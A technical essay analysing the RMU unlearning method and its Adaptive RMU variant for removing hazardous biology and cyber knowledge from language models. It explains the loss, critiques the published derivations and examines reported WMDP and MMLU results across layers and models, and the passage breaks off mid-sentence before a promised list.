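# Adaptive and layer-wise variants of representation misdirection for unlearning

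## How representation misdirection works and what must be set by hand

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) is a method for unlearning, which means training a finished language model to lose a chosen body of knowledge while keeping most of its other abilities. Ordinary training adjusts a model according to the text it produces. RMU instead moves the vectors inside the model towards a fixed random vector wherever the unwanted subject comes up. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced RMU together with a test of hazardous knowledge. Both were still in use in 2026, when *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* presented a newer method and compared it with RMU on the same test.

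Unlearning is meant to prevent misuse. A model that has learned from the virology literature could help someone build a weapon, and knowledge of computer security could similarly help someone carry out a cyberattack. Developers usually train the model to refuse such requests, but the knowledge remains, and attackers keep finding prompts (jailbreaks) that get past the refusal. Developers can also filter dangerous texts out of the training data, but anyone allowed to fine-tune the model later can put them back. Li and colleagues had in mind a company that keeps its model's weights private and sells access. The company can apply unlearning as the last step before it opens the service, so that a successful jailbreak yields little dangerous knowledge. They suggested giving vetted users, such as security researchers, the original model, because defenders need much of the same knowledge. Their case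 was weaker for models with public weights. Unlearning before release keeps attackers from misusing the model as released, but further training can bring the knowledge back, and they left that problem open.

### The loss and one training step

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each one as a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Zephyr-7B, the open chat model that this literature usually tests, has 32 layers and about seven billion weights. For each token, a layer combines information from that token and the ones before it, then adds the result to the token's vector. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. A token's activation at a given layer is its vector at that layer, and the activation norm is the Euclidean length of that vector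 (the square root of the sum of its squared entries).

RMU needs two collections of text. The forget set covers the subject to remove, and the retain set stands in for everything the model should keep. The loss, which is the number that training drives down, has one term for each:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t}\lVert h_t - c\,u\rVert^2\right] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\left[\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t}\lVert h_t - h_t^{\text{orig}}\rVert^2\right]$$

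Here $h_t$ is the activation of token $t$ at a chosen target layer of the model being trained, and $h_t^{\text{orig}}$ is the corresponding activation in a frozen copy of the original model. $L$ is the number of tokens in the text. $u$ is a random unit vector that stays fixed throughout training, and the steering coefficient $c$ sets the length of the target vector.

The forget term is the average squared distance between the activations and the target $c\,u$. It helps to write the square out, with $\theta$ for the angle between the activation and $u$:

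$$\lVert h - c\,u\rVert^2 = \lVert h\rVert^2 - 2c\,\lVert h\rVert\cos\theta + c^2$$

This term reaches zero only if the activation has length $c$ and points along $u$. It therefore changes length and direction together, and pushes the activation of every token in the forget set towards the same point, regardless of the token's meaning. Li and colleagues' first version, CUT, steered activations towards a "novice-like" direction. Further experiments led them to conclude that its effect came from the larger norm, so they replaced that direction with a random one and lost no performance.

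The retain term measures drift, which is how far activations on retain-set text have moved from their values in the original model. The retain weight $\alpha$ multiplies this term. Without it, training could minimize the forget term by sending activations on every subject to $c\,u$, which would wreck the model.

In one training step on Zephyr-7B, with layer 7 as the target layer, the training program runs a batch of forget-set passages, such as excerpts from virology papers, through the model as far as layer 7. It computes the mean squared distance between the token activations there and $c\,u$. Then it runs a batch of Wikipedia text through both the model and the frozen copy, computes the mean squared drift and multiplies that by $\alpha$. It adds the two numbers, computes the gradient of the sum and adjusts the weights slightly to lower the sum. Only the weights in layers 5, 6 and 7, the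 trained layers, change. The next step can use cybersecurity text, since Li and colleagues alternated between the two subjects.

This loop uses no questions, answers or predicted words and does not involve the 24 layers above the target, so the method takes little compute. It also needs little text. In *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024) trained at a learning rate of 0.00005 for 500 steps with four passages per batch, or about 2,000 forget-set passages of at most 768 tokens each. On the larger model Yi-34B, Li and colleagues found that activation norms on forget-set text rose sharply after around 200 steps. The norms stayed close to their original values on ordinary biology and computing texts, which were not part of the loss.

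A displaced activation disrupts the answer because the later layers were not trained on activations like it. If every token of a virology question leaves layer 7 as nearly the same vector, the later layers receive very little information about the question. Dang and colleagues argued that the logits then become partly random. They checked this on 3,260 test questions and found that the highest logit at each generated token tended to be lower than in the original model, a sign of low confidence. The output can be a wrong answer or nonsense. In the research note *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, the unlearned Zephyr-7B responds to a question about influenza with the word "The" and a long run of blank lines.

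### WMDP and MMLU

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a test built by Li and colleagues, has 3,668 multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote them, at a total cost of over $200,000. The questions cover precursors to dangerous knowledge and topics close to it, because publishing the dangerous knowledge itself would help spread it. To check that the public questions are a good proxy, Li and colleagues also tested Zephyr-7B on 122 biology questions that they had withheld as too sensitive. The model scored about the same on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning.

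Each question has four options, and the option letter with the highest logit counts as the model's answer. Random guessing gives 25%, and a lower score means more forgetting. A model that can only write gibberish still gets a score this way, so a result near 25% does not show whether the knowledge is gone or the model can no longer access it.

RMU does not train on the test questions, but its biology forget set consists of the PubMed papers from which the experts drew them. A developer with a less specific concern would usually have a forget set less closely matched to the test. For cybersecurity, Li and colleagues collected passages from GitHub and kept those that another language model rated at least 9 out of 10 for offensive technical detail. They did not apply unlearning to chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the damage to general ability. Chemistry therefore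 serves as a control, and Zephyr-7B's chemistry score was 45.8% both before and after RMU.

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) measures the knowledge a model retains after unlearning. It has 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, from law to college biology. Each question has four options, so chance accuracy is 25%.

Dang and colleagues measured Zephyr-7B at 63.7% on WMDP biology, 43.5% on WMDP cyber and 58.1% on MMLU before unlearning. (Li and colleagues reported 44.0% for cyber, a difference of about ten questions.) RMU lowered these scores to 31.2%, 28.2% and 57.1%, which match the model card for *Zephyr RMU*, the weights released by the Center for AI Safety. Li and colleagues call the resulting WMDP scores near random, but 31.2% is still clearly above chance, since guessing on the 1,273 biology questions would typically give a score about 1.2 points from 25%. RMU did much better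 than older methods. SCRUB, which was designed for image classifiers, reduced the biology score only to 43.8% and lowered MMLU to 51.2%.

The MMLU average obscures larger losses in some subjects close to the forget set. Zephyr-7B's score fell modestly in college biology, from 68.1% to 63.2%, but it fell from 52.4% to 25.9% in virology and from 65.0% to 45.0% in computer security. In a side experiment, Li and colleagues used RMU to remove knowledge of international and professional law. The score in jurisprudence, which they had meant to keep, dropped from 71.3% to 37.0%.

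### The choices left to the user

Someone who wants to run RMU on a new model has the following to decide, on top of ordinary training settings such as the learning rate:

- The steering coefficient $c$. Dang and colleagues found that a larger $c$ lowers WMDP scores faster and further, and also costs more on MMLU.
- The target layer. Li and colleagues searched from the third layer to the last and settled on early ones. The numbering invites mistakes: layer 7 here means the output of layer 7, which is the input to layer 8.
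- The trained layers. Li and colleagues found that the target layer and the two before it were enough. Within these they updated only the MLPs, the feed-forward part of each layer, because they take knowledge to sit there.
- The retain weight $\alpha$.
- The retain text. Li and colleagues had collected harmless biology and computing texts for this purpose, but RMU worked better with Wikitext, a general collection of Wikipedia articles. Their explanation is that a retain set too close to the forget set teaches the removed knowledge back. The price is that nothing in the loss marks where dangerous virology ends and textbook virology begins, and the virology score above looks like the result.
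- The number of steps. Li and colleagues tried 150, 300 and 500.

They published settings for three models. The table gives these with the scores before and after unlearning, in percent.

| Model | Target layer | $c$ | $\alpha$ | WMDP biology | WMDP cyber | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 7 | 6.5 | 1200 | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7 | 300 | 1600 | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |
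| Yi-34B | 15 | 300 | 350 | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |

The results are similar across the three models, but the settings are not. The steering coefficient $c$ is 46 times as large for Mixtral-8x7B as for Zephyr-7B, although the target layer is the same. Li and colleagues give the values but no rule for finding them. Other users have set $c$ even higher. On the model-sharing site Hugging Face, shirasko, in *qwen3.5-2b-rmu-baseball*, reports $c$ = 1000 and $\alpha$ = 100 for making a small Qwen model forget baseball, again at layer 7. Another model card, *gemma 2 2b it rmu golf*, lists $c$ = 1000 and $\alpha$ = 50 at layer 8 of a small Gemma model. These are minor experiments, but they suggest that model size is a poor guide to $c$.

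A user also can't tune $c$ and $\alpha$ separately. The forget term contains $c^2$, which is about 42 for Zephyr-7B and 90,000 for the two larger models, so a given $\alpha$ constrains the model far less when $c$ is large. To compare the settings, we can calculate how far retain-set activations must drift before the penalty equals $c^2$. This distance is $c/\sqrt{\alpha}$, or about 0.19 for Zephyr-7B, 7.5 for Mixtral-8x7B and 16 for Yi-34B. Some of that spread may be harmless, since a drift of 16 matters less in a model whose activations have large norms. But in that case the sensible value of $c$ also depends on the activation norm, which the original recipe never measures. Dang and colleagues found that a fixed $c$ of 6.5 stops working in Zephyr-7B's deeper layers, where the activations already have a larger norm than the target.

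Most later methods keep the two-term loss and change one part of the procedure. Adaptive RMU, from Dang and colleagues, sets the target's length based on the activation norm. Some methods choose the target and trained layers differently, or replace the random direction with one related to the model or the text. Others add further losses, mainly to make the removed knowledge harder to recover.

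## Scaling the random target by the activation norm

Adaptive RMU replaces the fixed target length $c$ with a multiple of the activation's original norm. Dang and colleagues proposed it in August 2024 and presented it at AAAI 2025. The idea came from an experiment in which they kept $c$ fixed and changed the target layer.

### Why a fixed length fails in deep layers

They ran RMU on Zephyr-7B, targeting each layer from 3 to 31 in turn. In every run they kept $c$ at 6.5, the value that Li and colleagues had published for layer 7, and trained the target layer and the two before it. RMU worked for target layers 3 to 10 but had little effect from layer 11 on.

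The activation norms may explain this. On forget-set text, norms in the early layers were below 6.5 before training and rose steeply toward that value during training. In the middle and later layers, they were already above 6.5 and training did not change them, so the forget term never converged. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* found the early-layer pattern in the released Zephyr RMU weights, where the activation norm on hazardous prompts jumps at the output of layer 7.

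Norms tend to grow with depth because each layer adds its output to the token's vector instead of replacing it. A target of length 6.5 is therefore longer than a typical activation in layer 7 and shorter than one in layer 20. This difference affects the forget term, which for a single activation is $\lVert h\rVert^2 + c^2 - 2c\,\lVert h\rVert\cos\theta$ and so depends on the lengths of the activation and the target as well as the angle between them.

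Take two activations with invented norms, 3 for a shallow layer and 40 for a deep one, and let both start perpendicular to $u$, so that $\cos\theta = 0$. (This is a fair starting point if an activation's positive and negative entries roughly balance. RMU draws the entries of $u$ between 0 and 1, so $u$ itself has no negative ones.)

For the shallow activation, the forget term starts at 9 + 42.25 = 51.25. If the activation turns to point along $u$ but keeps its length, the term falls to 12.25. Increasing the length from 3 to 6.5 then brings the term to zero.

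The deep activation's forget term starts at 1,600 + 42.25 = 1,642.25. Turning the activation fully toward the target only lowers the term to 1,122.25, about two thirds of its starting value. To remove the rest, the activation must also shrink to less than a sixth of its length. Shrinking matters far more than turning here, because an activation that shrank to zero without turning would have a forget term of just 42.25.

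The gradient is $2(h - c\,u)$, so each training step pulls the activation back along its own direction with strength $2\lVert h\rVert$ and pushes it along $u$ with strength $2c$. These strengths are 6 and 13 for the shallow activation, and 80 and 13 for the deep one. Training therefore mainly adds the random vector in a shallow layer, but mainly shrinks the existing activation in a deep layer.

Dang and colleagues report the flat norms but do not explain why the cancelling fails despite a loss of 1,642. Their set-up suggests some likely reasons. The trained layers can lengthen a shallow activation by writing the same vector, a multiple of $u$, for every forget-set token. To shrink a deep one, they have to undo what the earlier layers have built up, which differs from token to token. The AdamW optimizer also rescales gradients, so a larger loss does not by itself produce larger changes to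 the weights.

The retain term makes the problem worse. Suppose that training also changes the retain-set activations by 1% of their norm. With a retain weight $\alpha$ of 1,200, the penalty is 1,200 × 0.03², or about 1.1, in the shallow layer, where those activations have norm 3, and 1,200 × 0.4², or 192, in the deep layer, where they have norm 40. At the start of training, the forget term is 47 times the penalty in the shallow layer but less than 9 times the penalty in the deep one, so the same $\alpha$ restricts changes in the deep layer much more.

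The point about undoing earlier layers assumes that the activation is the token's full vector after the layer. In the master's thesis *Understanding the Effects of Representation Misdirection for Large Language Model Unlearning*, Dang (2025) writes that the experiments took the representation from the MLP module. If that means the MLP's output before the model adds it to the token's vector, the trained MLP could shrink it directly, and the explanation would have to rely on the other reasons. Either way, anyone copying the method needs to measure norms at the same point in the layer, because the two vectors can differ a lot in length.

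Even a partly successful run would change little at a deep layer. Suppose that training adds the full $6.5\,u$ to each activation without removing the original activation. The shallow activation then has a cosine similarity of 0.42 with the original, so its direction changes substantially, while the deep one has a cosine similarity of 0.99. Models like Zephyr rescale each token's vector to a standard length before a layer uses it, so the layers after the deep one would receive almost the same input as before. The effect depends on the target's length relative to the activation's, and a fixed $c$ does not keep that ratio constant across layers.

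### The derivation of the best coefficient

Dang and colleagues also tried to derive how long the target should be. They treat the layers after the target layer as one function $g$, and write $\hat h$ for the mean activation over the forget set. If someone adds a noise vector $\xi$ to $\hat h$, the output of $g$ changes. They call the relative size of that change the noise sensitivity:

$$\Phi = \frac{\lVert g(\hat h + \xi) - g(\hat h)\rVert^2}{\lVert g(\hat h)\rVert^2}$$

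RMU replaces $\hat h$ with $c\,u + \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the small error left over when training ends. This amounts to adding the noise $\xi = c\,u + \epsilon - \hat h$. They then describe unlearning as minimizing the noise sensitivity for this $\xi$. Because $g$ is too complicated to work with directly, they replace it with its Jacobian $J$, the matrix that best approximates $g$ for small changes in its input. The numerator becomes $\lVert J(c\,u + \epsilon - \hat h)\rVert^2$, which is a quadratic in $c$. Setting its derivative to zero gives

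$$c^{*} = \frac{\lVert J(\hat h - \epsilon)\rVert}{\lVert Ju\rVert}\,\cos\big(Ju,\; J(\hat h - \epsilon)\big)$$

The fraction is positive, so they conclude that $c$ and the cosine are positively correlated. They add that if $J$ does not distort directions much, a larger $c$ should go with activations that align more closely with $u$.

The algebra is correct, but the objective is backwards. Minimizing $\Phi$ picks the $c$ that keeps the later layers' output on the random target as close as possible to their output on the original activation, whereas unlearning requires that output to change.

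In the simplest case, $g$ passes its input through unchanged, so $J$ is the identity matrix. Ignoring $\epsilon$, the formula then reduces to $c^{*} = \lVert\hat h\rVert\cos\theta$. For an activation of norm 40 with a cosine of 0.05 to $u$, $c^{*}$ is 2. It is 0 if the two are perpendicular and negative if the cosine is negative, and it can never exceed the norm of the activation. Yet Dang and colleagues recommend a $c$ above the norm, and report their main results with a target five times as long as the activation.

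Dang and colleagues describe $\hat h$ as fixed and hold it constant when they take the derivative, so it cannot be read as the activation during training, which depends on $c$. That reading would help defend the objective, because RMU moves the activation towards $c\,u$ during training, which shrinks the difference in the numerator. The approximation is also a problem because a Jacobian describes small changes, and replacing an activation with a random vector several times as long is a large change.

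To check the predicted alignment, Dang and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B at layer 7 with $c$ set to 1, 2, 5 and 10, and measured the cosine between $u$ and the activations on the forget sets. The cosines rose with $c$, and at 5 and 10 they peaked close to 1. They take this as confirmation of the derivation, but they measured activations after training, while the formula uses the cosine for the original activations, which $c$ cannot affect.

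The result has a simpler explanation that doesn't require a theory of the later layers. The longer the vector that training adds to an activation, the more it determines the direction of the sum. Suppose again that training adds $c\,u$ to an activation of norm 3 that starts perpendicular to $u$. The cosine between the sum and $u$ is $c/\sqrt{9 + c^2}$, which gives 0.32, 0.55, 0.86 and 0.96 for the four values of $c$.

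Dang and colleagues acknowledge that the derivation does not directly determine which $c$ suits which layer. They therefore measured the noise sensitivity of layers 3 to 31 in Zephyr-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B by adding a fixed noise vector to the mean forget-set activation. Sensitivity fell with depth, and they infer that deeper layers need a larger $c$ for the same disruption.

This is better evidence than the formula, because here a higher $\Phi$ does mean more disruption, but it is probably another effect of the growing norms. For a layer that passes most of its input through, $\Phi$ is roughly $\lVert\xi\rVert^2/\lVert h\rVert^2$, so noise of length 1 gives about 0.11 when the activation norm is 3 and 0.0006 when it is 40. In the Zephyr model after RMU, noise added at layer 7 gave the lowest sensitivity at layer 8, which Dang counts as support for the minimization objective. The longer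 activations that RMU creates at layer 7 would produce the same dip.

Dang and colleagues make a related argument that a larger $c$ "could" add randomness to the logits, because the variance of $c\,u$ is $c^2$ times the variance of $u$. But RMU draws $u$ once and then keeps it, so the target is the same vector for every question and adds no variation between answers. Only the leftover error $\epsilon$ varies. Their measurements support the narrower claim that confidence in the generated tokens falls as $c$ grows, which they report in their conference slides. The highest logits of the unlearned model also cluster more tightly than those of the original, which does not look like randomness in the usual sense.

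The rule behind Adaptive RMU, that $c$ should exceed the activation norm, rests on the runs with $c$ = 6.5 and the norms recorded alongside them. Dang and colleagues credit the rule to their analysis but also say these observations inspired the method, and only the observations hold up. They show that a target shorter than the activation works badly in Zephyr-7B. They don't establish how much longer the target should be, or whether the norm is the right quantity to compare it with or just one of several that change with depth.

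### The Adaptive RMU loss

The loss keeps both terms of RMU and changes only the length of the target:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\,\big\lVert h - \beta\,\lVert h^{\text{orig}}\rVert\,u\,\big\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\,\lVert h - h^{\text{orig}}\rVert^2$$

As before, $h^{\text{orig}}$ comes from the frozen copy of the model. The scaling factor $\beta$ sets the ratio of the target's norm to the original activation's norm.

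The norm has to come from the frozen copy of the model. If it came from the model being trained, training could shrink both the activation and the target to zero. The forget term would then reach zero without aligning the activation with the random direction. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025), a later paper from the same group, also describes the norm as that of the reference model.

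Training is the same as in RMU, except that each step also runs the forget-set text through the frozen copy of the model. That copy's activation norm at the target layer, multiplied by $\beta$, gives the length of the target.

Taken literally, this takes more computation than RMU, which never needs to run forget-set text through the frozen copy. Dang and colleagues point out that the program can calculate the target length in the first iteration and cache it. The two models are still identical then, so the norm is available from the forward pass RMU already makes. This would explain their claim that the method adds no forward passes or gradient computations.

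Caching changes the method a little. In the loss as written, each text has its own target length, but a value cached in the first iteration cannot reflect the norms of the new texts drawn at each later step. If one cached value is used for the whole run, Adaptive RMU is RMU with $c$ set to $\beta$ times a norm measured at the target layer. The slides describe $c$ as adjusting dynamically during unlearning, which fits the written loss better. The two versions should behave similarly if norms vary little from text to text.

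The definition of the norm is also ambiguous. Dang and colleagues define the activation of a text as the average over its tokens. Averaging the vectors and then taking the norm gives a smaller number than averaging the norms of the individual tokens, because vectors that point in different directions partly cancel. For example, the average of two perpendicular vectors of length 40 has length about 28. The same $\beta$ can therefore produce quite different targets in two implementations.

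Dang and colleagues tried $\beta$ values of 2, 3, 5 and 10 and reported results for 5. They kept $\alpha$ at 1,200, as in RMU. With $\beta$ = 5, the hypothetical activation of norm 3 has a target of length 15, and the one of norm 40 has a target of length 200. The table compares these targets with the fixed one, again assuming that both activations start perpendicular to $u$ and that retain-set activations have the same norms as forget-set ones.

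| Original norm | Target length | Forget term at start | After turning only | Penalty for 1% drift | Forget term at start ÷ penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.5 (fixed) | 51.25 | 12.25 | 1.08 | 47 |
| 40 | 6.5 (fixed) | 1,642.25 | 1,122.25 | 192 | 9 |
| 3 | 15 (adaptive) | 234 | 144 | 1.08 | 217 |
| 40 | 200 (adaptive) | 41,600 | 25,600 | 192 | 217 |

Under the adaptive target, both activations have to change direction and grow fivefold in norm. The change in direction alone removes 38% of the forget term in each case.

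The last column matters most for tuning. If the original norm is $n$ and the relative drift on retain-set text is $\delta$, the forget term starts at $(1 + \beta^2)\,n^2$ and the penalty is $\alpha\,\delta^2 n^2$. Both scale with the squared norm, so $n$ cancels out of their ratio, and one value of $\alpha$ can balance the two terms similarly in shallow and deep layers. With a fixed $c$, the balance shifts as norms grow. *Mr. Snuffleupagus at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025), an entry in an unlearning competition that used Adaptive RMU, credits the scaling with making unlearning more stable, and the cancellation is one reason to expect that.

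Scaling the random target by the activation norm does not make all layers equivalent. Norms on forget-set and retain-set text may grow at different rates, and a 1% drift may do more harm in one layer than in another. A target near the end of the model also leaves few layers for the disturbance to pass through.

The table also shows a side effect in the shallow layer, where RMU already worked. The adaptive target raises the ratio there from 47 to 217, which tilts training towards forgetting. With $\beta$ = 5, the target is longer than 6.5 whenever the original norm is above 1.3. Part of any gain over RMU in an early layer could therefore come from the target being longer rather than adaptive.

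### What remains to tune

Dang and colleagues claim that Adaptive RMU reduces the computation needed for tuning by a factor of $L$, where $L$ is the number of layers. They reason that RMU needs a grid search over both $c$ and the target layer, whereas Adaptive RMU, for a given layer, needs only a search over $\beta$. This comparison is uneven because it counts the search over layers for RMU but not for Adaptive RMU. For a given layer, RMU also needs only a search over $c$.

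A fairer count might start from four candidate lengths and the 29 layers in their experiment. A full grid takes 116 runs with either method. But if the best $\beta$ is the same at every layer, a user can find it at one layer in four runs and then use it on the other 28, for a total of 32 runs. This cuts the number of runs by a factor of 3.6, which is worthwhile when each run means training and testing a model. The saving depends on that assumption, though, and in the group's own experiments with $\beta$ fixed at 5, scores still varied widely from layer to layer.

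The better argument for $\beta$ is that it is a ratio, so it at least gives someone with a new model a sensible place to start, whereas $c$ means little without knowing the length of the activations.

Dang and colleagues acknowledge that they tuned $\beta$ by hand with a grid search and that the problem is therefore not fully solved. The same admission appears in the thesis a year later. The summary in the slides says that the method "eliminates the need of hyperparameter tuning", but this does not fit the experiments or another slide, which says that the method still needs a grid search.

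There is also some evidence that the norm is not enough to determine the best length. *REVS* (2024), which presents a different method for removing sensitive information, used RMU as a baseline and tuned it separately for two models and two kinds of data, US social security numbers and email addresses. The target layer was 7 throughout. These are the settings that came out:

| Model | Data | $c$ | $\alpha$ | $c/\sqrt{\alpha}$ |
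|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Social security numbers | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Llama-3-8B | Email addresses | 1,000 | 1,000 | 32 |
| GPT-J-6B | Social security numbers | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-J-6B | Email addresses | 0.161 | 329 | 0.009 |

Each model uses the same layer for both datasets, so activation norms are unlikely to differ anywhere near 1,000-fold between them. Yet the chosen $c$ differs by a factor of 1,000 in one model and about 6,200 in the other. The last column gives the drift at which the retain penalty equals $c^2$, and it shows that the different values of $\alpha$ don't explain the spread in $c$.

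I would not read too much into the exact values.

The *REVS* experiments applied RMU to a single sensitive token at a time, with learning rates more than ten times as high as Dang and colleagues used. A search can also return an extreme value when several values work about equally well. But the spread is hard to reconcile with the idea that multiplying the activation norm by a number between 2 and 10 gives a good target length.

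*Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) builds on baselines that include Adaptive RMU. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) still uses the original RMU and independently tunes the target layer, the trained layers, the choice of weights within them and $c$ by hand.

Comparing Adaptive RMU with RMU in a deep layer, with $c$ fixed at about five times the norm measured there, would show how much the adaptive scaling contributes. Li and colleagues used $c$ = 300 at layer 15 for Yi-34B, which suggests that a long fixed target can work further into a model. Dang and colleagues' layer-by-layer comparison kept RMU's $c$ at 6.5 throughout, so it compares Adaptive RMU with a target that is too short for most of the layers, according to their own norm measurements.

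## Reported gains and sensitivity across layers, models and texts

At layer 7 of Zephyr-7B, RMU uses a steering coefficient that Li and colleagues chose for that very layer, which makes it the fairest place to compare RMU with Adaptive RMU. Dang and colleagues trained both there, with $\beta$ = 5 for Adaptive RMU, and got these scores in percent:

| | WMDP biology | WMDP cyber | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
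| Original model | 63.7 | 43.5 | 58.1 |
| RMU | 28.8 | 28.8 | 56.8 |
| Adaptive RMU | 23.7 | 26.5 | 55.0 |

Adaptive RMU removed more hazardous knowledge but also cost more general knowledge. MMLU fell by 3.1 points, compared with 1.3 for RMU.

The 5.1-point advantage in biology overstates the extra forgetting. Guessing gives 25%, only 3.8 points below RMU's score, and a score of 23.7% does not indicate more forgetting than 25%. Scores in this range can also depend on how often each letter is the correct answer, because a model that has lost the subject may pick the same letter every time. In cyber the advantage is 2.3 points, or about 46 of the 1,987 questions.

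The biology score can also differ by a few points between two RMU training runs. Li and colleagues' RMU model scored 31.2% with the same target layer, $c$ and $\alpha$ as the one that scored 28.8% here. This 2.4-point difference is almost half the gap between the two methods. Dang and colleagues report one score per setting, so it's hard to tell how much of the remaining gap is due to chance.

The bigger doubt is whether Adaptive RMU improves the trade-off between WMDP and MMLU scores or only moves along it, since a longer target lowers both scores in ordinary RMU too. A fair test would raise $c$ until RMU also lost 3.1 points on MMLU, then compare the WMDP scores. Dang and colleagues varied $c$ at layer 7 but compared Adaptive RMU only with RMU at $c$ = 6.5.

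### A tie at β = 3

The same group measured both methods again for *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* and no longer found the advantage. That paper reports the average of the biology and cyber scores, so the table averages the 2024 scores in the same way. It also adds results for two other models, all at layer 7.

| Model | Year | Method | WMDP average | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
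| Zephyr-7B | 2024 | RMU, $c$ = 6.5 | 28.8 | 56.8 |
| Zephyr-7B | 2024 | Adaptive RMU, $\beta$ = 5 | 25.1 | 55.0 |
| Zephyr-7B | 2025 | RMU, $c$ = 6.5 | 28.2 | 56.8 |
| Zephyr-7B | 2025 | Adaptive RMU, $\beta$ = 3 | 28.6 | 56.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 2025 | RMU, $c$ = 6.5 | 31.7 | 58.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 2024 | Adaptive RMU, $\beta$ = 5 | 26.3 | 55.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 2025 | RMU, $c$ = 20 | 31.4 | 60.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 2024 | Adaptive RMU, $\beta$ = 5 | 28.1 | 60.0 |

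RMU's result on Zephyr-7B hardly changed between the two papers, so the change comes from Adaptive RMU. The appendix of the later paper lists nearly the same settings as before, including layer 7, $\alpha$ = 1,200 and 500 steps, but it sets $\beta$ to 3 instead of 5 without giving a reason. For some of the other methods, the group describes a grid search and how it chose the final values, but for RMU and Adaptive RMU it lists only the values it used.

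With $\beta$ = 3, Adaptive RMU scores almost the same as RMU, as expected if $\beta$, at a single layer, is another way of setting $c$. The two targets would have the same length if the activation norm at layer 7 were about 2.2. Raising $\beta$ from 3 to 5 lowered the WMDP score by 3.5 points and the MMLU score by 1.7 points.

The remaining difference of 0.4 points on WMDP is too small to interpret. Other tables in the same paper list scores of up to 28.7 for unmodified RMU, instead of 28.2. Adding weight decay, a routine training option that keeps weights small, raised the score to 28.9, and dropout, which randomly zeroes some values during training, raised it to 29.5. On the paper's eight further tests, such as TruthfulQA for common misconceptions and HellaSwag for everyday inference, the two methods never differed by more than 0.7 points.

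The comparisons for Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B are rough because they combine results from two papers with slightly different training set-ups. On Mistral-7B, Adaptive RMU again lowered both WMDP and MMLU scores more than RMU did. It compared best with RMU on Llama-3-8B, where its WMDP score was 3.3 points lower and its MMLU score only 0.3 points lower. This could be a real advantage, or $c$ = 20 may have been a little low for RMU on that model.

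The MMLU average also hides large losses in subjects close to the unlearned material. After RMU, Mistral-7B still averaged 58.2% on MMLU but scored 25.0% in college biology, which is chance level, and 33.0% in computer security. Llama-3-8B scored 34.7% and 29.0% in these two subjects. However, Li and colleagues' Zephyr-7B, a fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B, kept 63.2% in college biology with the same $c$, layer and $\alpha$ as Mistral-7B. Dang and colleagues give no scores by subject for Adaptive RMU on these models, so the MMLU averages do not show which method damages neighbouring subjects less.

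### Averages over the layers of Zephyr-7B

The reported advantage is much larger away from layer 7. For target layers 3 to 10, Dang and colleagues found that Adaptive RMU scored an average of 13.1 points lower than RMU in biology and 3.6 points lower in cyber. For layers 11 to 31, the differences were 15.6 and 9.6 points.

The paper reports an overall improvement of 14.3 and 6.6 points. These figures give equal weight to two ranges of layers, although one range has 8 layers and the other has 21. Weighting every layer equally gives 14.9 and 7.9, so the reported figures slightly understate the improvement.

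The RMU baseline's fixed $c$ matters much more, even in the early layers, where RMU was supposed to work. The biology gap at layer 7 is only 5.1 points, so the other seven early layers, for which nobody had tuned $c$, must average about 14.2 points to give the mean of 13.1.

The deep-layer averages also show that the forgetting was incomplete. RMU had little effect from layer 11 on, so its biology scores there were close to the original 63.7%. Adaptive RMU's average was 15.6 points lower, or about 48%, and the same calculation for cyber gives about 34%. On average, Adaptive RMU therefore left more than half of the original biology margin above chance. The averages also leave out MMLU, so they don't show how much general knowledge the models lost.

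### Yi-6B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, layer by layer

Dang and colleagues ran Adaptive RMU with $\beta$ = 5 on three more models, again targeting each layer from 3 to 31. They did not run RMU for comparison here, so these results can't show an advantage over it. They do show how predictable the method is, and neighbouring layers often gave completely different results:

| Model | Target layer | WMDP biology | WMDP cyber | MMLU |
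|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B | original | 64.8 | 41.1 | 60.0 |
| | 7 | 26.1 | 25.5 | 56.5 |
| | 8 | 63.3 | 39.3 | 59.9 |
| | 9 | 26.2 | 25.6 | 56.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | original | 71.2 | 43.9 | 62.0 |
| | 9 | 36.0 | 26.3 | 59.6 |
| | 10 | 65.1 | 32.5 | 61.8 |
| Mistral-7B | original | 67.3 | 44.1 | 58.7 |
| | 10 | 26.1 | 26.7 | 47.4 |
| | 11 | 27.6 | 25.7 | 35.1 |
| | 12 | 31.4 | 26.5 | 54.5 |

Adaptive RMU reduced Yi-6B's biology accuracy almost to chance at layers 7 and 9 but barely changed it at layer 8. The length of the target vector is a poor explanation, because activation norms are unlikely to jump at one layer and return to normal at the next. The simplest alternative is that the layer 8 training run failed, which could be tested by repeating it with another random vector. At layer 11 of Mistral-7B, the method removed the hazardous knowledge but also lowered the MMLU score by 23.6 points.

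Dang and colleagues say that Adaptive RMU makes unlearning effective in most layers. Whether that is true depends on the standard. If it is enough to remove half of the biology score above chance, 52 of the 87 runs on these three models succeed. A developer would want more than that. Suppose that both WMDP scores have to be below 30% and that MMLU may fall by at most 5 points. Then only 12 runs succeed:

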